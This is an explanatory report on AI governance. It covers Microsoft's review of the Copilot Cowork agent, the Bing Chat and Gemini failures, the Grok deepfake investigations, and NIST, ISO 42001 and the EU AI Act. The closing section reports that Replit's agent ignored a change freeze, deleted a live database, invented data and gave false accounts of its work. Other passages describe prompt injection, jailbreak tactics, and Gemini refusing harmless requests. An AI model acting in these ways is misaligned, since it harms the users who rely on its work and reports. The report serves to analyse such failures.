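The rewrite also separates core requirements, which always apply, from scenario requirements for particular cases such as agents or the most advanced models. This structure is meant to replace the growing pile of separate guidance, since Microsoft can now change the rules for agents without revising the rest. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether any of its abilities or uses call for extra checks. One new scenario covers chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. Developers must take steps to stop these chatbots behaving as if they were human and to help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled with them, with stronger protection for young people. Microsoft's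 *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) says the company reserves some of its strictest measures for systems with the most significant hacking abilities.

Microsoft also criticizes older methods for examining one model at one moment, which misses the effects of an agent's tools and memory. The 2022 Standard already required monitoring and yearly reviews, but an agent can change a great deal in a year. Microsoft now relies more on controls that operate while an agent is running, and has released the tools ASSERT and the Agent Control Specification for turning written policies into tests and runtime rules.

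### Copilot Cowork, from risks to release

Copilot Cowork is an agent that works inside a company's Microsoft 365 account. An employee describes a task in ordinary language, and Cowork can send emails with attachments, schedule meetings and manage a calendar. Microsoft put it through a sensitive-use review because it is an agent, but the Transparency Report does not say which of the three triggers it met.

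The review followed the steps of mapping, measuring and managing risks, terms that Microsoft takes from a US government framework. The Sensitive Uses team worked with Microsoft's red team to map the risks. They were most concerned about harmful content, inaccurate or unreliable work, prompt injection (for example, through an email that Cowork reads), and jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around the model's safety rules.

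The product team then built its own tests of how well Cowork resisted the attacks, whether it avoided harmful output, and whether it kept to its task and the relevant material. Microsoft reports that the results "showed a higher degree of resistance" without a loss of performance. It does not say higher than what, or publish any scores, so a customer cannot judge how often an attack would still succeed.

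The safeguards are easier to assess. Cowork has only the permissions of the employee it works for. It must get approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the employee gave permission in the original instructions. It also warns the employee if it detects a possible prompt injection, marks its work as AI-assisted, and refuses to rate individual employees' performance.

Both main limits leave some risk. A finance director's permissions may cover most of a company's confidential files, so an agent with the same permissions could still do a lot of damage. The exception to the approval step is convenient, but it could weaken the protection against prompt injection. If an employee tells Cowork to answer all of today's emails, the employee gives permission before Cowork has read them, and one could contain a planted instruction that Cowork would have to detect by itself.

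Microsoft released Cowork to customers in an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to everyone else in June. The delay gave the team time to find problems in real use while fewer people were exposed to them. The team also published an application card that covers Cowork's uses and limits. An application card is Microsoft's version of a system card for a finished application.

Problems can still emerge after a release. In another case in the report, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log. Microsoft relied heavily on a second set of logs to find out who might have been affected, analysing more than 90 million entries. It found no evidence of harm to customers and repaired the standard log.

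### What the review figures leave out

Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 sensitive-use cases since 2019. It received over 450 of them, about a quarter, between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents. Nearly 30% involved systems that Microsoft built for particular customers, and about a fifth of these systems were in healthcare and life sciences. (A summary page in the Transparency Report gives the figure for agents as a share of generative AI reviews, but two more detailed passages give it as a share of sensitive-use cases.)

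In the same year, staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release. Microsoft cannot give each one the attention that Cowork received, so a risk that isn't covered by the short questionnaire used to assign requirements could go unnoticed. Microsoft has added quality checks to the process but does not report how often they find a product in the wrong category.

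It also does not report how many releases the reviewers refused or changed. Some of its case studies describe changes. While testing an earlier image model, MAI-Image-1, the team noticed that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children the user had not asked for. The team made the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures. But Microsoft chose which cases to publish, and all of them end with a release.

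Microsoft is more open about problems that people report to it. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and turned more than 600 of them into full AI safety or security cases. The company published a breakdown of its cases by type, including the 28% that turned out not to be vulnerabilities. It could also publish how many systems passed sensitive-use review unchanged, passed with conditions or never went ahead. A low number of refusals could mean that the reviewers were weak, but teams may also have fixed problems or dropped bad ideas before review. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to see what the teams first proposed as well as what they released.

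## Gemini's image generator and Bing Chat: the move to generative AI

Microsoft had a Responsible AI Standard, a review office and red teams when it released Bing Chat, its search engine's chatbot, in February 2023. Within days the chatbot was insulting users. A year later Google tuned Gemini's image generator to show people of many ethnicities, and it produced pictures of Black soldiers in Nazi uniform. Both companies had tried to prevent harm, but the field had developed its best methods for systems that score or label people. Those methods check a fixed set of outputs against a right answer, and a generative model has neither.

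### Testing without an answer key

ProPublica could check COMPAS's scores by counting who later reoffended, but nobody can do this for a chatbot. If a user could take a conversation in ten directions at each turn, there would be 100,000 possible conversations of five turns and a million billion of 15. Most messages also have no single correct reply. Thousands of pictures would satisfy a request for "a doctor", and people would disagree about whether some others did.

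Testers can only try a sample of inputs, so rare failures go undetected. A system that fails at a rate p passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 test conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At a million conversations a day, that would mean 1,000 failures daily. Even this estimate assumes that the test conversations resemble those of real users.

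### Bing Chat's long conversations

Before the launch, Microsoft prepared mainly for harmful content and deliberate misuse. By its own account, red teams attacked both the underlying OpenAI model and the search product, and engineers simulated conversations with another model as the user so they could check many replies. Microsoft then opened the chatbot to a limited group. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week, says the group included people in more than 169 countries.

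Most of the feedback was positive, but conversations of 15 or more questions could go badly wrong. Digital Trends' *Microsoft responds to ChatGPT Bing's first week of trial by fire* quotes the chatbot as writing, "I want to be human." Newman's *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI* quotes an exchange in which it accused a user of trying to deceive it and added, "I have been a good Bing." During a two-hour conversation with New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

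Microsoft's first explanation was that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*. Its second was that the model tended to match the tone of the user's messages. Both fit how a chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so one hostile answer makes another more likely. A tester who starts a new conversation after every few questions removes that history and may never see the problem.

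Microsoft had also not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment", according to TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days*. People chatting for amusement have less reason to stop than people looking up a train time.

Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day (gHacks, *More Chatting, More Learning*). The limits were crude, but they kept conversations short enough that testers had some chance of covering them. They also prevented long conversations that were useful or harmless, and Microsoft soon began to relax them. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reports a later daily limit of 120.

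Microsoft concluded that it could not have learned all this in a laboratory, and in May it called the preview critical to offering the chatbot to more people (Microsoft, 2023). This is partly convincing, since no test team could have predicted everything users would try. But testers can easily hold a 50-question conversation once someone thinks of it. An early release also helps only if someone acts on the complaints, and there had already been a warning. In November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum about rude replies from a chatbot called Sydney, the internal name for the Bing feature. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested earlier versions in India.

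### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Earlier image generators had often reproduced stereotypes, such as showing mostly white men when asked for a chief executive, and Google wanted to avoid this. Users soon found that Gemini showed people of different races in scenes where this made no sense. Gizmodo (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to generate images of white people. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

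The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* and named two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Google did not say how the tuning worked. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2021, suggested to the Washington Post that the company might have been adding words about ethnicity to users' requests before the image model received them. An instruction like that would treat these requests alike:

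| Request | Should the pictures show a range of people? |
|---|---|
| someone walking a dog | Yes, because the user has not said who the person is |
| a doctor | Yes, although people may disagree about how wide a range |
| a Black teacher in a classroom | Not of race, because the user has specified it |
| German soldiers in 1943 | Hardly any, because the picture makes a claim about history |
| Vikings in a new musical | It depends on the casting, so the chatbot could ask |

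The kind of fairness measure used for predictive models can miss errors in generated images. Suppose an image generator makes 100 pictures of doctors, all white, and 100 pictures of German soldiers in 1943, none of them white. Half of the 200 pictures show white people, so a measure that compares the groups' overall shares would show perfect balance, even though both sets are wrong. Measuring each request separately would reveal the problem, but someone would first have to choose a target for each one. For "a doctor", the target could be equal shares, the make-up of the profession, or the make-up of the population of the user's country.

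Microsoft's Standard covers stereotyping, demeaning and erasing groups under a single goal, but the Gemini case shows that avoiding one of these harms can cause another. An image generator that shows doctors of many ethnicities corrects a stereotype, but if it also shows an ethnically mixed Nazi army, it hides that the regime persecuted people for their race.

Gemini failed this way without being attacked, and a tester with a list of ordinary history questions would probably have found the problem in an afternoon. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the company would improve its launch processes, evaluations and red teaming (Michigan Public, 2024). Gemini began generating pictures of people again in August 2024, at first only for paying subscribers.

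### Policies, red teams, guardrails and staged release

A generative model has no answer key to be tested against, so a company has to write a content policy instead. The policy describes outputs the product must not produce, such as instructions for making a bomb, and gives borderline examples so that different reviewers make the same decision. This works well for harms that someone has anticipated, but a policy on violence, sex and hatred would not have covered a picture of a Black Viking that contained none of them. A policy that lists only what to block also makes every refusal look like a success, which can hide the excessive caution that Google found in Gemini. Testers therefore also need a list of harmless requests that the system should answer.

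Red teaming can find failures missing from both lists. A tester might disguise a forbidden request as fiction, split it into innocent-looking parts, or spend an hour trying to provoke the chatbot. One success proves that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users will run into it. The results also depend on who the testers are and what they think to try. A team focused on criminal uses may never test an ordinary request, such as one for a picture of a medieval king. Companies often turn what the red team finds into tests they can repeat on each new version, with automated judges to grade the thousands of replies.

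Guardrails usually come in layers. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests and gives it standing instructions. One filter checks the user's request, and another checks the output before the user receives it. Suppose users make 1,000 harmful requests. If the first filter stops 90% of them and the second catches 80% of the rest, only 20 get through. This assumes that the filters make unrelated mistakes. If both fail to recognise the same slang, the second may catch almost none of the 100 requests that passed the first.

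Extra layers also cause more false alarms. If each of the two filters wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, a product with a million harmless requests a day will block almost 20,000 of them. A filter that examines one message at a time can also miss a conversation that gets worse gradually, as Bing Chat's did.

Companies use staged release to find what the other methods missed. They offer the product to a small group, study logs and complaints, and widen access if the results are good. They keep monitoring after that, because users' behaviour changes and people share new ways around the guardrails. Staged release can reveal uses that nobody predicted, like long conversations for entertainment. It is much worse at finding harm that users don't want to report, including harm to people who don't use the product at all. Early users also suffer the effects of whatever goes wrong, so the method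 suits mistakes that the company can correct afterwards.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI launched a feature for altering pictures with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) describes how users found that they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs without their consent. Most of the victims were women and girls. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

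Unlike Microsoft, xAI could have foreseen this use before a public release, because software that removes clothes from photographs had been online since 2019. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) cites research in which up to 95% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography. The rule Grok needed was also much simpler than Gemini's. Whether to show a range of people depends on the request, but a chatbot never has a good reason to sexualise a photograph of a child, or of an adult who has not agreed. A written policy and filters on requests and outputs could have stopped the straightforward requests, though not every attempt.

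Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, repeats a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. EU law also requires X to assess serious risks from its service every year, which is a kind of impact assessment. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok, the component that caused the harm, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

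Musk at first laughed at some of the images, and Dupré reports that the companies took weeks to get the situation under control. xAI announced technical restrictions in January. According to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June, and guides to evading the restrictions were circulating publicly.

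SpaceX, which now owns xAI, replied that the users responsible had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to bypass its safeguards. In its statement, reported in Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026), the company added that it acts against such accounts and notifies the police. Bypassed safeguards may explain some of the later cases, but they are a poor explanation for the first weeks, when users could simply ask for deepfakes.

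### The official investigations

Regulators and prosecutors on both sides of the Atlantic have opened cases over the Grok images, but none of those described here had a reported final decision by early December 2026.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation of X in January. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In October Ofcom began deciding whether X had met its legal duties. By then X had improved the checks that keep children from seeing pornography, so Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, also reports findings that Grok still sexualised pictures of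 people when users said the subjects had not consented.

The European Commission opened its own case on January 26. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says the Commission will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether X sent it a risk assessment before deploying them. The case makes risk assessment, which many companies treat as internal good practice, a legal question. Vergnolle wrote on December 3 that the case would test whether the Commission can enforce the rules at all, since no one disputes that child abuse images are illegal.

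French police searched X's Paris office in February as part of a wider criminal investigation that includes the Grok images. Musk did not appear for questioning in April. In May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

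Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX on November 23, alleging that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users and misled the public about its safety. The suits rely on state consumer protection laws (Chen, 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*). Three teenage victims in Tennessee have brought a separate lawsuit.

The EU has banned AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against making such images, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover. The ban took effect on December 2, but a day later nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

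### How priorities changed

Bing Chat also gave an early sign that people could become attached to a chatbot. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. Microsoft's rewritten Standard now has requirements on the subject, and Anthropic tests how its models respond in long conversations about self-harm. The audits of COMPAS and face-analysis software covered nothing similar, since the people those systems assessed never talked to them.

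Two older priorities, publishing error rates for separate groups of people and documenting training data, received less attention as concern grew about content safety, misuse and emotional reliance. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, for example, has less detail on both than the original model card format specified. Governments have changed their emphasis too. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias.

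Researchers still measure bias, though. Raza and colleagues found that many standard tests for generative models cover bias and toxic language, but few cover privacy, deepfakes or failures of whole agent systems. The tests therefore still lag behind the harm that Grok caused. Many bias tests also work differently now. Gender Shades measured how often a product failed particular groups of people, whereas a model can now pass a bias test by answering set questions about fictional people.

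The older measurements are still necessary when an employer uses a general-purpose model to rank job applicants, because Karvonen and Marks found that such models can favour some demographic groups. A content filter would not detect this bias, since each rejection can be polite and plausible. It appears only when someone compares results across groups.

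## The NIST framework, ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act

Google and Microsoft wrote the rules that their own reviewers applied. Few organisations that buy AI systems have the staff to write their own, but they can start from existing rules. Three sets are especially well known: a voluntary framework from NIST, the US agency for measurement and technical standards; ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that auditors use to certify companies; and the European Union's AI Act, which is law.

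Suppose a hospital buys a system that ranks discharged patients by how urgently a nurse should call them. The hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month. About 60 of them will become seriously ill again, and the nurses have time to call 100.

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that one such system, software American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care, predicted patients' future costs instead of their illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software ranked Black patients too low. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those it picked from 17.7% to 46.5%.

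### The NIST framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It lists seven traits of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST accepts that these can conflict. For example, the hospital could choose a simpler model whose rankings a nurse can follow, but lose some accuracy.

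The framework sorts the work into four functions. Under "govern", the hospital decides who answers for the system, who may switch it off and what it expects of suppliers. Under "map", it writes down what the system is for, who will use it, and whom it could harm and how. Careful staff would find out at this stage what the ranking actually predicts, which was the flaw in the American software.

"Measure" covers testing. The hospital could run last year's records through the system to see whom the nurses would have called. Suppose the top 100 patients in a typical month include 42 of the 60 who fell ill again. Calling 100 patients at random would reach only about six of them. But the system misses 8 of the 40 who speak the local language well (20%) and 10 of the 20 who do not (50%).

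Under "manage", the hospital decides whether to go ahead, which risks to tackle first and how to respond to mistakes. It might reserve some of the 100 calls for patients the nurses choose themselves.

The framework does not specify whether missing 50% of a group is acceptable. NIST leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk, although it advises stopping if severe harm is happening or imminent. NIST does not inspect anyone or issue certificates. Microsoft used three of the framework's functions in its review of Copilot Cowork, and it too devised its own tests.

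In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists 12 risks that the technology creates or makes worse and just over 200 suggested actions. Some of the risks, such as help with making chemical weapons, hardly concern a hospital. Others would matter if the hospital's system used a language model to read doctors' notes and write a reason for each ranking. The model might invent a diagnosis, which NIST calls confabulation, or a nurse might trust a fluent explanation too readily. The profile also covers parts from other companies, such as a model that the supplier can replace. Like the original framework, it doesn't set thresholds that a system must meet.

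### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs part of its work, not for what the work produces. The best-known example, ISO 9001, covers quality. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI.

To meet it, the hospital's leaders would have to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and choose a method for assessing risk. Staff would assess how each system could affect people, keep records, audit their own work and correct what they found. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and suppliers. The hospital would have to state which controls it applies and justify leaving out the rest.

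Independent certification firms carry out the audits, because ISO does not certify anyone. The auditor first reads the hospital's documents, then visits to check that staff follow them. For the ranking system, the auditor might ask for the impact assessment, check that someone with the right authority approved it before the nurses began using the system, and trace one complaint from the log to the correction. Shorter audits normally follow each year, and a full one after three years. In July 2025 ISO and its partner organisation, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard on how certification firms should do this work.

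A certificate therefore confirms that the hospital has a process and follows it. If the hospital had decided to accept a model that misses half the patients in one group, the auditor could question how it reached that decision, but the standard sets no limit on how many patients a model may miss. The auditor also checks only a sample of records and does not retest the model.

Amazon Web Services announced its ISO 42001 certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Microsoft has a certificate that covers Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each certificate has a stated scope, and Amazon's first one covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. A hospital that builds on Bedrock is not certified as a result, and it can learn little from a supplier's certificate about whether the product suits its patients.

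### Risk classes in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and some forms of manipulation. High-risk systems are legal but subject to detailed requirements. With some other systems, including chatbots, people must be told that they are dealing with AI. Most of the rest have few requirements or none. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

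A system can be high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It can have one of the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, or it can be a regulated product (or a safety component of one) that needs an outside assessment. Small differences in what the hospital buys would change the answer:

| What the system does | Likely class |
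|---|---|
| Books follow-up appointments in order of discharge date | not high-risk |
| Decides whom an emergency department treats first | high-risk as a listed use |
| Predicts from medical records which discharged patients will fall ill | probably high-risk as a medical device |

The law firm Osborne Clarke says the draft expressly names emergency triage and excludes tools for managing appointments. The hospital's system belongs in the last row because, under EU medical-device law, software that informs treatment decisions usually needs an outside assessment. The system stays in the same class even if nurses make the final decision, because the draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

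The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, and make the system log its own activity. It must design the system so that people can oversee it, and test its accuracy and security. It must also complete a conformity assessment before selling the system, then monitor it and report serious incidents. The hospital has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

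Even here, the Act sets no limit on how many patients a ranking may miss. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider has to declare the level the system achieves. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail.

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document these models, give companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act says may pose "systemic risk", must also test for that risk, reduce it and report serious incidents.

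A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the code's commitment on who manages systemic risk. The commitment requires developers to assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

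### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, moved the dates.

| Rules | Start date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | February 2, 2025 | apply |
| AI literacy of staff | February 2, 2025 | apply, in a weaker form since July |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | apply |
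| Disclosure of chatbots and marking of generated content | August 2, 2026 | apply; systems already on sale had until December 2 to start marking |
| Ban on AI for child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images | December 2, 2026 | apply |
| High-risk systems with a listed use | December 2, 2027 | postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | postponed from August 2027 |

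The EU said the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that should supervise companies were not ready on time. For now, the hospital's clearest duty under the Act is to help its nurses understand the system. Medical-device and data-protection law apply as before.

The postponement may last longer for some products. A high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union treats a whole type of system as on the market once the first unit is sold. If the supplier sells its ranking system to one hospital in July 2028, it can keep selling the same design to others for years without meeting the high-risk duties. This rewards suppliers for selling an early version and then avoiding significant changes, even those that would help patients.

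The July amendment also makes bias testing easier. Providers and deployers may now process data on race or ethnicity to find and correct bias, if other data would not be enough and they meet strict conditions on security and deletion. The hospital could use such data to check whether its system repeats the error that Obermeyer found, although as a deployer it is not required to do so.

### Applying the rules to an agent

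Suppose the hospital replaces its ranking system with an agent that reads patients' records, decides whom to contact, sends messages and books appointments. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, so they are not a separate category. The document calls these views preliminary.

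The EU AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions, contracts and advertising. *Mind The Gap* (2026) calls this a basic flaw, because an agent works out new ways to reach a goal while it runs, and nobody can list them in advance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) defends the approach as a deliberate choice to regulate what systems do, so that lawmakers do not have to rewrite the definition whenever the technology changes.

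The objection is weaker for the hospital's agent than for a general assistant. The hospital can state that the agent is for follow-up care and limit its actions to match, so that it can read discharge records and book calls but not alter a prescription. The agent's purpose is then clear even though its exact steps are unpredictable. An assistant sold for any kind of office work has no such boundary. Under the Commission's draft, a system that its provider presents as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently limits or excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests they are allowed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) welcomes this as much-needed clarity.

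The provider can also change. A hospital that buys a general assistant, connects it to patients' records and uses it to rank patients has changed the assistant's purpose. If that makes the system high-risk, the hospital becomes its provider and takes on the longer list of duties. Adding a tool does not always have this effect, and connecting the assistant to the canteen menu, for example, would not make the hospital its provider.

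The company that sold the assistant must normally give the new provider documentation, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. But the Act releases the company from this duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. The draft guidelines give sellers a reason to include this restriction. A hospital that ignores it could then be legally responsible for an agent it cannot properly inspect.

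A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its model and tool suppliers, setting out the information and access the provider needs. This might help the hospital, but the rule exempts free open-source tools, and it is unclear how it applies when the seller has forbidden the use. The Commission is preparing guidelines on these responsibilities.

Several agents can also count as one system. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), if one agent summarises records and another uses the summaries to rank patients, the draft would classify them together. The hospital could not avoid the rules by splitting the work between agents that each seem harmless.

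The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that this is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider could therefore plan monthly retraining in advance, with limits on how far accuracy may fall, and stay within the original approval. Letting the agent cancel appointments without a nurse's consent would be much harder to fit within that approval, because it changes how people oversee the system.

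Gradual changes are harder to classify. An agent that keeps notes may begin to treat some patients differently although nobody has modified it, and the definition does not make clear whether that counts. The duty to monitor a system after its sale may catch the problem, but only if someone measures how the agent treats different patients.

NIST's framework and ISO 42001 are looser on these questions. Under NIST's framework, the hospital can revise its account of the agent's purpose at any time and should keep monitoring, but no particular change forces it to start again. ISO 42001 requires new impact assessments at planned intervals and when the organisation proposes significant changes. The auditor may not arrive until months after the hospital has connected a new tool. Both documents have users set out what they expect of suppliers, but neither settles who is liable. In *The EU AI Act and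 the new rules for building AI agents*, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body for open agent software, recommends reviewing the classification whenever the agent's purpose, data access, tools or affected users change.

### New work on agent standards

On February 17, 2026, NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three areas of work: helping industry write standards, supporting open-source protocols that let agents work with other software, and researching agents' security and identity. NIST asked for comments by March 9 on securing agents, and by April 2 on a paper about identity and authorisation, meaning how a system can identify the agent making a request and determine what it may do. It also planned to hold sessions from April on what keeps particular industries from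 adopting AI.

For the hospital, the work on identity could be the most useful. If the agent logs in with a nurse's account, the hospital cannot tell from its records which of them opened a patient's file. A separate identity for the agent would make that clear and let the hospital limit it to narrower permissions than the nurse's. But the initiative began with consultation rather than requirements, and its stated aims include wide adoption and American dominance in the technology as well as security.

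European standards bodies are writing the technical standards for the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* found that the drafts did not treat agents as a category either. In July, however, the EU added "Agentic AI" to the list of technologies that authorities use to record which systems an outside assessor is competent to assess. The entry creates no new requirements for agents, but it should make it harder for an assessor that knows only older software to approve one. The European Commission has also invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security. Singapore has gone further and published a whole framework for agents.

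### Flexible frameworks and binding rules

The EU's delay supports the case for flexible frameworks. Lawmakers set the dates in 2024, but the standards that companies needed were not ready, and the duties were postponed by a year or more. The hospital could have used NIST's framework throughout, applying the four functions to its ranking system in 2023 and to its agent in 2026, and spending more effort on the agent because it can do more harm. A fixed list of tests might have missed the dangers of an agent that sends messages by itself.

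The framework's flexibility is also a weakness, because an organisation can use it without changing anything. The hospital could map its risks, measure the 50% of patients missed in one group, decide to tolerate it, and truthfully report that it had used the framework. Patients could not appeal to NIST. An ISO auditor can withhold a certificate, but the hospital pays the auditor and can operate without one.

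The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, enter business premises and order access to an AI system, provided it supervises that system. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. The systems it supervises include many agents whose developer also built the underlying model, but national authorities still supervise medical devices. These powers help only where there are duties to enforce, and most of the duties that concern the hospital start in 2028.

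Laws and customers can give companies reasons to follow voluntary documents. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 can protect a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's work on agents to influence purchasing requirements and the supervision of financial institutions.

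The hospital can use the same method in its purchase contract. It could require the supplier to report how many patients the system misses in each group, give notice before replacing the model, and take the system back if the results exceed an agreed limit. These terms would bind the supplier before 2028, but the hospital would still have to choose the limit.

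## Replit's deleted database and Singapore's framework for AI agents

In July 2025 Replit's AI agent deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to change nothing. The customer recovered the data, so the lasting damage was small. The incident is still a useful test of the framework for AI agents that Singapore published six months later, because the customer described the failure day by day and Replit confirmed the deletion.

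### How the agent deleted the data

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who start software businesses. On July 12 he wrote about trying Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software from descriptions in ordinary English. Replit promoted this method, known as vibe coding, to people who cannot program. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin had a prototype within hours. Within days he had run up more than $600 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, and he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood.

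On the eighth day, Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and had given him false information about a test. He had also declared a freeze on all changes and, according to SFist (2025), told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent nevertheless ran commands that wiped the live database. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

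Lemkin says he repeated one order eleven times in capital letters, but the agent didn't follow it. SaaStr's account links the order to the freeze, while The Register quotes his remark alongside another failure, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after its database queries came back empty, and had run commands without permission. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part", as Fortune (2025) reports. This account is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what the system did.

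The agent also wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database, so Lemkin could not restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

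### Why a content filter would have missed it

Many of the guardrails that companies built for chatbots check for harmful content, such as threats or sexual images. The command that deleted Lemkin's records would have contained none. Developers routinely delete test data, and a command that is harmless there can be disastrous in a live database. To tell the difference, a filter would need information about which database the command would reach and whether a freeze was in force.

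The agent's false statement about the rollback would probably have passed as well, because it was polite and technical. Only someone who checked it against Replit's documentation or tried the rollback could have found the mistake.

### What Replit changed

On July 20, Masad publicly called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

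Replit's main change was to separate development from production, the live version that customers use. Until then, a Replit app had used a single database for both, which SaaStr admits it never suspected. Professional programmers have long kept the two apart so that an experiment cannot damage real data.

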